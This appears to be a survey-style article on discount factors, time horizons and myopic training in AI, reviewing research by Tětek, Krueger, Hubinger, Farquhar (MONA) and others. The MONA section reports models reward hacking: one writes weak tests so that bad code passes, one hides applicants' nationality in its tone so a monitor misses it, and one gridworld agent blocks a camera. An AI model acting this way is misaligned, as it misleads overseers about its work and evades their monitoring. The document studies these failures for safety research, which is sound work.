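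Tim's opponent objected that chess is no evidence about whether to discount in the utility function, since the timing of a win doesn't matter, and added that a planner that has to stop early should estimate the value of everything beyond that point. Without such estimates, nobody would put up with school for a higher income later. An orchard planner that looks only five years ahead can still choose to replant if it values young trees for the fruit they will bear later. So the reviewing component might be able to replace the discount with a better estimate of later value, without more computing power.

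Sending every change through the discounting planner doesn't give complete protection either, because the planner gives little weight to what a new helper will do later. One LessWrong commenter worried that an AI with a very short horizon might throw a brick at someone. EulersApprentice replied that this was better than an AI with the patience to take over the world, and that a thrown brick would at least provide data on what was wrong with the utility function. Vladimir_Nesov answered: "It could throw a paperclip maximizer at you." An AI with a half-life of one second would give only a millionth of full weight to anything a helper did after 20 seconds, so it might start a helper that has no discount, as long as the helper was useful at first. An AI with the discount in its goal might do the same.

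### The loss from a wrong discount

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculate how much an agent can lose by using the wrong discount factor and whether self-modification increases the loss. At every step, their agent earns between 0 and 1 unit and chooses the program that will act at the next step, as in the model of Everitt and colleagues. Changing the program has no direct effect on the environment or the agent's utility, and no human corrects the agent. The correct discount factor, γ\*, reflects what the designers care about. The agent optimises perfectly but uses a lower factor, γ.

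The worst case is a choice between two streams of utility that the agent values equally. For γ = 0.9 and γ\* = 0.99, they look like this:

| Stream | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ\* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit at each of the first six steps, 0.18 at the seventh, then nothing | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Nothing for seven steps, then 1 unit at every step forever | 4.8 | 93.2 |

If the agent picks the first stream, the designers lose about 87 units, out of the 100 that an agent could earn at most by their standard. Tětek and colleagues prove that no other situation is worse. Their general bound is

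$$\frac{(1+\gamma^*)\,(\gamma^*)^{k-1} - 1}{1-\gamma^*} - x\,(\gamma^*)^{k-1}, \qquad x = \frac{1+\gamma-\gamma^{1-k}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $k$ is the agent's half-life in steps, rounded up, and $x$ is what the first stream pays at step $k$. In the example, $k$ is 7 and $x$ is 0.18.

(The paper also has a simplified version, but it appears to lack a minus sign in an exponent. As printed, it gives a loss of 113.7 units out of 100. With the sign, it gives 87.2, in agreement with the full formula. If $h$ is the half-life before rounding, the corrected version is $(2\gamma^{*h} - 1)/(1 - \gamma^*)$.)

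The loss shrinks slowly as the agent's discount approaches the correct one. It can be as much as 75 units at γ = 0.95 and 42 at γ = 0.98.

The most the designers can lose from any step onwards stays at 87 units even if the agent can modify itself, because a perfect optimiser with an exponential discount never installs a program that is worse by its own standard. But the designers can lose that much from the first step, and the agent won't repair the mistake because it isn't a mistake by the agent's standard.

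Tětek and colleagues get similar results for other kinds of wrong information, with limits on the loss that do not grow with time. With γ = 0.9, a perfect optimiser could earn at most 10 units. It loses at most 0.2 of them if its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, and at most about 1.7 if its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to 0.01.

### Small errors in optimisation

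The results are very different for an agent that has the right information but doesn't optimise perfectly. Tětek and colleagues define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best ones available, by its own discount. If it can modify itself, the expected loss from step $t$ onwards can be as large as

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

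At the start, the agent weights a loss of δ units at step $t$ by only $\gamma^{t-1}$. Its total error at the start is at most ε, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ can't exceed ε, but δ itself can be much larger. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss can be about 1.7 units by step 50. By step 67 it can reach 10 units, the most the agent could still earn.

The proof includes an agent that loses this much. At every step, it replaces its program with a slightly different one. These programs earn 1 unit per step up to step 66 and nothing afterwards. At the start, all the utility after step 66 is worth less than 0.01 units to the agent, so a choice that loses it is within the agent's margin of error.

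The possible loss doubles with every half-life. An error of 0.01 is a thousandth of the maximum of 10, so it can become a total loss in ten half-lives. With γ = 0.99 and an error that is again a thousandth of the maximum, this takes 689 steps instead of 67, but that is still about ten half-lives. Better optimisation helps only a little, because even with an error a thousand times smaller, a total loss would take only 20 half-lives, or 20 seconds for an AI with the one-second half-life that EulersApprentice suggested.

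Whether this matters depends on why the discount is there. If the designers care about later results as little as the agent does, they lose at most 0.01 units, as measured at the start. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to add a discount for practical reasons, for example because optimising the long-term future takes too much computation. Those designers will care about step 67 as much as they did about step 1, yet the owners of the orchard, say, could get 66 good harvests and then no fruit.

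The agent could also lose its discount in this way. In the earlier example with two plans, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 immediately would lose the agent 3.9 units, so an ε-optimiser with ε = 0.01 wouldn't make the change. But if the change takes effect at step 58 or later, the loss is worth less than 0.01 units at the start. An imperfect agent might therefore become patient by mistake, even if the discount was part of its goal.

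Designers who kept a copy of the original program could limit the damage by restoring it. Tětek and colleagues assume that the original program chooses within ε of the best option in any situation, which includes the situation at step 67. Restoring it at that step would lose at most 0.01 units compared with keeping the current program, and could gain almost 10. Their model leaves out this kind of correction, and they see their results as a reason to research it further.

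These are worst-case bounds, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do this badly. An agent reaches them only if it uses its whole margin of error on changes that ruin its later performance. Real errors would probably be more random, and an agent that changed its program only when it expected a gain would make fewer of them. But the bound is an average over what the agent might observe, so the loss in an unlucky case can come much sooner. For example, if the agent makes a one-in-a-thousand observation, it could install a program that earns nothing from the second step onwards. This would lose 9 units when it happened, but only 0.009 on average.

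The assumption that changing the program has no direct effects may also be too optimistic. Suppose a shortcut in the code immediately saves computing time worth 0.02 units but stops the program from working after step 66. At γ = 0.9, everything after that step is worth less than 0.01 units to the agent, so even a perfect optimiser would install the shortcut.

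## How training procedures tune the discount factor

When engineers leave the choice of γ to an outer optimiser, training has two loops. In the inner loop, the training algorithm holds γ fixed and searches for the policy with the highest discounted reward. The outer loop compares the policies that different values of γ produce and keeps the γ whose policy does best on some other measure, often the total undiscounted reward in a test run.

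Suppose the outer optimiser tries γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 on the earlier choice between plan S (1 unit at every step) and plan L (nothing for 20 steps, then 5 units at every step). The inner loop settles on S at 0.9 and on L at 0.99, since the ranking reverses at about 0.923. Over a test of $T$ steps without discounting, S earns $T$ units and L earns $5(T-20)$ once its payments have started, so L wins if the test runs for more than 25 steps:

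| Length of test | Score at γ = 0.9 (plan S) | Score at γ = 0.99 (plan L) | γ the outer optimiser keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 20 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 25 steps | 25 | 25 | Either |
| 30 steps | 30 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 400 | 0.99 |

The discount can change this way whether or not the agent wants it to. An agent with γ = 0.9 in its goal would give up as much as 3.9 units to avoid the change, but it has no control over the outer optimiser. Designers who want a short horizon therefore have to keep the test short as well. If they set γ to 0.9 and then let an outer optimiser tune it on 100-step tests, they will probably lose the short horizon they built in.

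The 100-step test doesn't favour 0.99 either. Every γ above 0.923 leads to L and scores 400, so the outer optimiser could just as well keep 0.93 or 0.999. Agents with those two settings would score the same on the test but behave very differently when offered a plan whose reward arrives after 200 steps.

### A parameter of the problem or of the method

Tuning the discount factor γ to get better results makes sense only if γ isn't itself part of what the engineers want. Textbook definitions don't settle whether it is. According to course solutions from the University of Edinburgh, definitions of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, sometimes include γ but often omit it, and Richard Bellman's original 1957 definition didn't include it.

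Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto argue in their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, that γ can drop out of the problem when a task goes on forever and the learner can't store a separate best action for every state. Such a learner may have to choose between a policy that is better in some states and one that is better in others, so it needs a single score for each policy. A natural score is the average discounted value of the states the policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them.

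Call this score $J$, and let $\bar r$ be the policy's average reward per step. The value of each state is the reward expected there plus γ times the value of the next state. In the long run, the next state is distributed in the same way as the present one, so averaging over visits gives

$$J = \bar r + \gamma J, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad J = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}$$

Changing the discount factor γ multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The objective is equivalent to maximising average reward. γ still affects how quickly and how well the algorithm learns, but it is a parameter of the learning method rather than part of the objective.

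By this score L beats S at every γ, even 0.1, because L averages 5 units a step in the long run and S averages 1. The agent with γ = 0.9 preferred S because it compared the plans from the first step, with 20 empty steps ahead of it. The long-run average gives those 20 steps no weight. So the argument shows that γ is only a tool if the engineers care about the long run. It doesn't apply to someone who wants an AI to judge each plan from the present moment and reject the slow ones, as EulersApprentice did.

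### Why a short horizon can score better

Even when its test is long, an outer optimiser often sets γ well below 1, because the inner loop has to learn from limited data. Petrik and Scherrer reported early on, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, that an artificially low γ can significantly improve the solution when an algorithm only approximates the best policy. People had generally assumed that a lower γ would speed up the calculation but make the solution worse.

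*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains the effect as overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. The paper distinguishes two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, is part of the problem and is used to score the policy in the real world. The guidance discount factor, γ, is a setting of the planner, which estimates a model of the world from data and uses γ to find the best policy for that model.

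A lower γ leaves fewer policies for the planner to choose from. At γ = 0, the best policy takes the highest immediate reward in every state, whatever happens next according to the data. If there are no ties, only one policy does this. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on where the actions lead. Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy that could be best at one γ could also be best at any higher γ. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and for γ close enough to 1 at least 256 of them could be best, provided some states offer better rewards than others. With more candidates, it is more likely that one of them looks best by chance.

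Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much value the planner loses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the planner has seen each action $n$ times in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} \;+\; \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

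where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be best at γ. The first term is the loss from planning with the wrong discount, and it vanishes as γ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best compromise is therefore usually somewhere in between, and it moves up as data accumulate. The bound is too loose for choosing an actual number. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90, when no policy can lose more than 100.

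Their experiments measured the size of the effect on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, scoring every policy with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ = 0.99. The planner was given 5 to 50 sequences of ten random actions each. The best γ rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, far below the 0.99 used for scoring. An engineer who looked only at the planner's setting would conclude that it was built to plan for the next step or two, although its designers wanted it to plan about a hundred steps ahead.

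Jiang and colleagues then used cross-validation in an outer loop to choose γ. The procedure divides the data into three parts, plans with two, scores the plan on a model built from the third, and repeats this with the parts rotated. No fixed γ was best for every amount of data, but cross-validation came close to the best fixed γ at each amount. It chose a higher γ as the data improved, so the planner gave more weight to later rewards without anyone having decided that it should.

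The same thing happened when the planner had a perfect simulator but limited computing time. In a game about collecting rock samples, episodes typically lasted hundreds of steps, but the planner did best when it looked only a moderate number of steps ahead. The best depth increased as Jiang and colleagues raised the number of simulated move sequences from 5,000 to 20,000 and then to 100,000. This supports the worry that a discount in the planner weakens as an AI becomes more capable.

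Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a low γ can be exactly equivalent to something that has nothing to do with time. They study temporal-difference learning, in which a program estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state $s$ by nudging it towards the reward it just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Suppose the correct discount factor is $\gamma_e$ and the program uses a lower γ. Its estimates will go through exactly the same sequence of values if it uses $\gamma_e$ but also pays a penalty of

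$$\lambda\, V(s)^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{2\gamma}$$

for the size of its estimates, with the rewards multiplied by $\gamma_e/\gamma$ and the size of each nudge by $\gamma/\gamma_e$. For $\gamma_e$ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05 and the rewards are 10% larger. Penalties of this kind are a standard way to prevent overfitting, since they stop a program from forming extreme estimates on thin evidence. One can therefore describe the same training run as an impatient learner or as a patient learner that distrusts large numbers, and both descriptions are correct.

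Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots for up to 200,000 steps and scored the results by total undiscounted reward. With the full number of steps, a γ of around 0.99 did best, and with fewer steps lower values generally did better. The pattern varied a lot between tasks, so they advise engineers to try a range of values for each task and amount of data. They expect a low γ to help less when the data cover some states much more thoroughly than others, because the penalty equivalent to a low γ has little effect on states that the program rarely visits.

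### Changing γ during training

If the best γ rises with experience, it makes sense to raise γ during training. Researchers did this by hand in the 1990s, sometimes starting from γ = 0 and increasing it only after the program had learned something. Amit and colleagues mention a similar schedule in OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2.

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, had the program learn γ as it played. Let θ stand for all the adjustable numbers in the agent's neural network. The inner loop uses a sample of experience to change θ slightly, in a direction that depends on γ:

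$$\theta' = \theta + f(\theta, \gamma)$$

The outer loop measures how well the new network does on a second sample, using a score $J'$ that has its own fixed discount factor γ′. It then asks how a slightly different γ would have changed θ′, how that would have changed the score, and moves γ accordingly:

$$\Delta\gamma = \beta\,\frac{\partial J'(\theta', \gamma')}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{\partial f(\theta,\gamma)}{\partial \gamma}$$

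Here β sets the size of the change. (Xu and colleagues write the general rule with a minus sign, for an error to be reduced. They also allow it to include the lingering effects of γ on earlier updates, but they left these out in their main experiments.)

If γ could alter γ′, the outer loop might pick whichever discount made the score look largest, as the hedonistic agent did. Fixing γ′ prevents this. Xu and colleagues ran a further outer loop by hand to choose γ′, trying four values and looking at the scores in the games.

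They tested the method on 57 Atari video games. The scores below are medians across the games, as a percentage of a human player's score, for episodes that began from positions in human play:

| Discount factor | γ fixed at this value | γ learned, with γ′ at this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 144% | 233% |
| 0.995 | 212% | 268% |

When episodes began with a few idle moves, learning γ added 89 percentage points at 0.99 but only 18 at 0.995, so the benefit is smaller for engineers who have already found a good fixed value. A higher fixed γ didn't always improve results. The median score was 209% at 0.998 but only 115% at 0.999, although a game counts late points the same as early ones.

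A small example in the same paper shows that the two discounts can differ widely. A program had to predict total reward in a process that alternated between steps with a steady reward of 0.1 and steps with a random reward that averaged zero. The outer loop didn't discount (γ′ = 1) and could set a different γ for each state. It learned a high γ for the steady steps and a low γ for the random ones, because counting rewards beyond a random step mostly added noise.

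The learned γ is whatever makes the next update most useful, which needn't be close to γ′. This can even send it the wrong way. Suppose a policy picks L with some probability and S otherwise, and the inner loop adjusts that probability in proportion to the difference in value,

$$V_L - V_S = \frac{5\gamma^{20}-1}{1-\gamma}$$

The outer score uses γ′ = 0.99, so it favours L. At γ = 0.9 the difference is −3.9, and the inner loop pushes the policy towards S. At γ = 0.91 the push is weaker, at −2.7, so the outer loop raises γ until the inner loop favours L. Below about γ = 0.86, however, lowering γ weakens the push, because all the totals shrink. The difference is −4.7 at γ = 0.8 but only −3.3 at γ = 0.7. Starting from 0.8, the outer loop therefore lowers γ and ends up near 0, with a policy that still moves towards S. Multiplying the totals by 1 − γ would prevent this, as would trying a few widely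 spaced values of γ.

Looking only one update ahead is another limitation. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the usual practice and mentions later work in which looking several updates ahead improved performance.

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) tries several values. Its agent learns 32 policies at once, each with its own level of exploration and its own γ, between 0.99 and 0.9999. These discounts have half-lives from 69 to about 6,900 decisions. Before each game, a bandit algorithm chooses which policy to play, balancing policies that have scored well against those it has rarely tried. It uses the total undiscounted score for each game, and considers only the last 160 games because the policies keep changing. During data collection, it picks a policy at random half the time.

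Long horizons matter in some of these games. In *Skiing*, the player gets no reward until the end of the run, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. At γ = 0.99, a gate missed 1,000 steps before the finish would hardly affect the discounted total. Badia and colleagues expected low-γ policies to make more progress early in training and high-γ policies to do so later. The bandit can adapt to such a shift without a preset schedule. Agent57 was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, but it also had other improvements, including a new way to represent values and a longer memory window during training, so this result doesn't show how much the choice of γ contributed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) builds on Agent57 and its method of adjusting γ.

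Badia and colleagues set in advance the discount factors that the bandit could select. Designers who wanted to restrain an AI could likewise cap γ, or fix it at a low value and let the outer optimiser tune everything else.

### Concern for the future at γ = 0

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether fixing γ at 0 is enough to make learners optimise only for the present step's reward. They added an outer loop that couldn't change γ.

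Each learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. At every step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on what it did the step before:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always loses half a unit of reward now and gains one unit at the next step. An agent that planned ahead would cooperate at any discount factor γ above 0.5, but one with γ = 0 should always defect. The designers want the agent to defect, because this shows that it isn't sacrificing present reward to improve its future situation.

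The outer loop was population-based training. Many learners trained in parallel, and after a fixed interval the procedure replaced the worst 20%, measured by reward at the last step of the interval, with copies of the best 20%. The copies included the learners' policies as well as their settings. The procedure then randomly varied only one setting for all the learners, the learning rate, which controls how much a learner changes after each reward.

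The learners often came to prefer cooperation when the outer loop was used with a large population and a short interval, but almost never did without the outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it. γ was 0 in every learner throughout, so checking that setting would not have revealed a problem.

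With an interval of ten steps, the outer loop's longer horizon could explain the cooperation, because a learner that always cooperates is in a better position by the last step than one that always defects. But cooperation also appeared with an interval of one step, when the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this was due to a correlation between a learner's successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, and is being rewarded for that.

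A population of five without inner learning shows how this could work. If all five cooperate and one starts to defect, it gets 1/2 while the others get 0, so the outer loop replaces one of them with a copy of it. Two steps later, both defectors have already defected and get −1/2, so the outer loop begins to replace them with cooperators. Each learner gains from defecting for only one step, which isn't long enough for defection to spread.

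Two further experiments distinguished between the explanations. In one, Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only for intervals longer than one step, as expected if a longer view was responsible. In the other, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward for each action. With γ = 0, 10 out of 30 learners still ended up cooperating most of the time. They had mostly seen cooperation follow cooperation and defection follow defection, so their averages for the two actions were almost equal. This required a particular starting point, and from an ordinary one the learners always defected. Still, γ = 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, even without an outer loop.

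Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move each learner to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner comes after it, and gains no advantage over its rivals when the outer loop compares them. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, though learners in small populations with short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run that used swapping produced mostly cooperative behaviour.

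Swapping learners between copies of the environment failed in a more realistic test. Krueger and colleagues simulated a service that recommends news articles and tries to predict which ones its users will click. Showing people an article increases their interest in the topic, and people who like what they see use the service more. A recommender can therefore improve its accuracy by making its users more predictable. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster. At the same level of accuracy, they caused more change than ordinary recommenders only when that level was above 60%, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit their influence on users. Swapping didn't noticeably reduce the change. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies become different from each other,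 so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another.

These are toy environments, and the news simulation was built to include feedback between articles and users. But the mechanism requires only that systems be repeatedly selected by results that depend on earlier actions. A company that trains several versions of an assistant, releases each for a month and builds on the one that kept the most users is also running an outer loop, even if every version was trained with a horizon of one conversation. Context swapping would be awkward here because the company would have to keep moving users between versions.

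### Language models

Tuning γ is less useful when training language models. In a common form of reinforcement learning for them, the model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a grader scores the finished answer. If each token counts as a step, then at γ = 0.99 the first token of a correct 1,000-token answer gets about 0.00004 of the full credit. At γ = 0.999 it gets 37%, but only 0.00005 in a 10,000-token answer. Training this way would do little to reinforce beginning with a careful analysis whose benefit appears only at the end.

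Trainers can avoid the problem by setting γ to 1, and some methods have no γ to set. In the usual form of group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model in 2025, the model writes several answers to the same question. The algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average and gives every token in the answer the same credit. Leading AI companies publish few details of their training settings, so it is hard to tell how many use a discount factor below 1 in 2026, or tune it.

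With γ = 1, the horizon depends on the length of the episode instead, as it does for BoMAI. If developers trained a model on the choice between S and L, 20-step episodes would reinforce S and 30-step episodes would reinforce L. Developers who want a model to handle longer projects have a reason to lengthen its training tasks, which has much the same effect as raising γ in an Atari agent. How far ahead the training rewards planning depends on the length of the tasks and the timing of the scores.

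Developers can also encourage speed by subtracting a little from the score for every token, which works differently from a discount. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token and a score of 1 for a correct answer, another 1,000 tokens of reasoning are worthwhile if they raise the chance of being correct by more than 10 percentage points. That threshold is the same whether the model has already written 100 tokens or 10,000, and a large enough final reward would justify any delay.

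## Whether a trained model values time as its training did

A discount in the training algorithm, like a penalty for every token, only changes which actions score well. It doesn't put a preference about time into the finished model, because training reinforces high-scoring actions whatever led the network to take them. If the network has something like a goal, goals with very different time horizons can lead to the same actions in training.

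Suppose developers use γ = 0.9 and 20-step episodes to train a model on the earlier choice between plan S (1 unit at every step) and plan L (nothing for 20 steps, then 5 units at every step). Episodes this short reinforce S. A model that discounts at γ = 0.9 will choose S. So will a model that counts every step equally and wants as many units as it can get in the time available. The developers then give the model a job that lasts 100 steps:

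| What the model values | Choice in training | Value of S over 100 steps | Value of L over 100 steps | Choice on the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units discounted at γ = 0.9 | S | 10 | 6.1 | S |
| All units equally | S | 100 | 400 | L |

Both models get the best possible score throughout training, so the algorithm does not correct either. Adding 100-step episodes would correct the second model, because S still scores higher at γ = 0.9. But a model that behaves impatiently in every episode of up to 100 steps could still treat a ten-year project differently. It could also have no such goal, only a habit of picking whichever plan gives reward first.

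### The dispute over myopic training

Some AI safety researchers hoped that myopic training, which rewards only near-term results, would produce models that ignore the far future. *Open Problems in Myopia*, co-written by Evan Hubinger, presents agents with a discount factor of γ = 0 as a possible route to a safe AGI. The post calls this a discount rate of zero, though in the usual terms it is a rate of 100% per step. Its main example is an agent that imitates a person. In theory, the person would only take safe actions, and an agent that cares only about the present step would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier. The post concedes that an imperfect imitation would be unsafe.

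Hubinger developed this hope in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). A critic in the discussion objected that an AI able to change the world's prospects would have to design something like a system of tiny machines, whose good effects come much later. If the AI as a whole produces far-sighted designs, the critic thought, it doesn't matter that its parts are short-sighted, just as it doesn't matter that a computer's transistors have no model of the future.

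Hubinger agreed that the designs would have distant effects, but meant something else by myopia. Another commenter explained that a model that imitates each step of a person's planning will reproduce the person's far-sighted plans for the person's world. It can still be short-sighted about its own training, in that it doesn't give a worse answer today to influence how the algorithm will change it tomorrow. This seems right, but Hubinger also thought that this kind of imitation would probably not be capable enough and that developers would need a more powerful short-sighted objective. A third commenter doubted that one exists.

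All this assumes that developers can produce a model that is short-sighted in the intended sense. Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training in 2020, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) summarises the worry as a risk that the model learns to do its own optimising. One defender of myopic training agreed that it wasn't particularly likely to produce short-sighted thinking, but wanted it for a different reason.

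The reason was that it lets an overseer rate each action by whether it looks like a good idea, instead of rewarding results. A small mistake in a long-term reward can make a catastrophe the best way to score, but the defender thought a small mistake in ratings was unlikely to. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game once learned to go round in circles collecting points. A person rating each of its actions would have disapproved of the circling.

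A critic answered that the overseer needs some basis for rating actions, and that if the overseer approves of whatever should lead to the most berries, the agent will learn the same steps towards power that a berry-maximiser would take. The defender replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. This reply depends on the overseer recognising the attempt.

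The critic also worried about usefulness. If an agent sends an email in ordinary training, the developers can withhold reward until the reply shows whether the email was any good. In myopic training, someone has to judge the email when the agent sends it. The overseer could wait for the reply before rating the email, but then an agent that manipulated the overseer over several steps would get approval for all of them. The defender hoped to avoid this by making the overseer more capable than the agent, for instance by letting other AI systems help. So the argument became mostly about how well people can judge an action in advance.

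### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned the idea of approval into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. MONA sets γ to 0 and gives the agent a present reward with two parts:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The agent can learn to give up immediate reward for a later benefit that the overseer understands, but it is not rewarded for pursuing a benefit that only the agent can foresee.

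Farquhar and colleagues prove that at any step a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence them all. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the person who approves its action.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They focused on hacks that take at least two steps. In the first of three tasks, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and got a reward if the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the reward was lower and the code was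 better. The researchers repeated each kind of training ten times.

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never detected this. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced the ordinary model's performance but didn't affect the MONA model's.

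In the last task, an agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent could earn more reward by blocking the camera's view and pushing in two boxes. Agents that optimised over a long enough horizon did this, and the MONA agent didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to finish the task at all, but they could still find one at which it finished without blocking the camera.

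In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether the reward at the second step affected what the model learned about the first. This is good evidence that a short horizon in training can prevent a planned hack, but weaker evidence about long projects, because each episode has only two steps.

Another experiment supports the critic's point about waiting for the reply to an email. Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision, and used the outcome as the approval for the rewritten application. The hack returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality. The discount factor γ was still 0, but the approval now depended on the later result.

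MONA doesn't stop hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model can still write code that looks up the expected outputs. MONA also keeps a model from learning good strategies whose benefits nobody can see in advance. Expert players thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, and see it as preparation for AIs whose plans people can't evaluate.

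Farquhar and colleagues claim only to remove the incentive that reinforcement learning provides, not to determine the model's goals. They note that agents with short-sighted training can still act over longer periods, just as language models that learn to predict one token at a time can write coherent paragraphs. If developers have given the model a character by other means, it may pursue hacks that this stage of training never encouraged. A mistake in the loan task illustrates how a model's existing tendencies can persist through training. The experimenters got a sign wrong and rewarded the ordinary model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone, probably because it already tended not to mention it.

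MONA might even encourage long-term goals. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that models are more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the training episode if developers train them to pursue long-term goals, either in long episodes or in short ones meant to produce long-term optimisation. Approval for steps that will help later looks like the second kind of training. To find out whether the trained model cares about distant results, a developer would have to put it in a new situation where it could follow a long-term plan that no overseer would approve of, and none of the three tasks does this.

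### What language models choose when asked

Researchers have measured language models' time preferences mostly with questions borrowed from economics. They ask a model to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, vary the amounts and delays, and fit a curve to the answers. Early results suggested that models were impatient. In *LLM economicus* (2024), which used sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, every model discounted more steeply than people do.

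Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, money at that delay had a weight of one half. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with general ability and the exponential fit got worse.

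Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future. The hyperbolic shape of the discount curve doesn't establish this, because the hyperbola 1/(1 + κt) can be steep. At κ = 1 per day, a payment 30 days away keeps only 1/31 of its weight. They also left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent discount curve, so the result covers only the more consistent models. They checked that GPT-4o's general preferences were stable across languages, wordings and option labels, but didn't include the questions about delayed money in those checks.

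The discount questions turn out to be much less stable. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. They then took two small models from the Qwen3 family and searched for each question's tipping point, by raising or lowering the later sum until the answer changed. With a hyperbolic curve, the half-life is 1/κ:

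| Who answered, and how | κ per day | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| People, questionnaire | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Claude and Gemini, questionnaire | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-4B, median tipping point | 0.018 | 56 days |
| Qwen3-8B, questionnaire | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-8B, median tipping point | 0.057 | 18 days |

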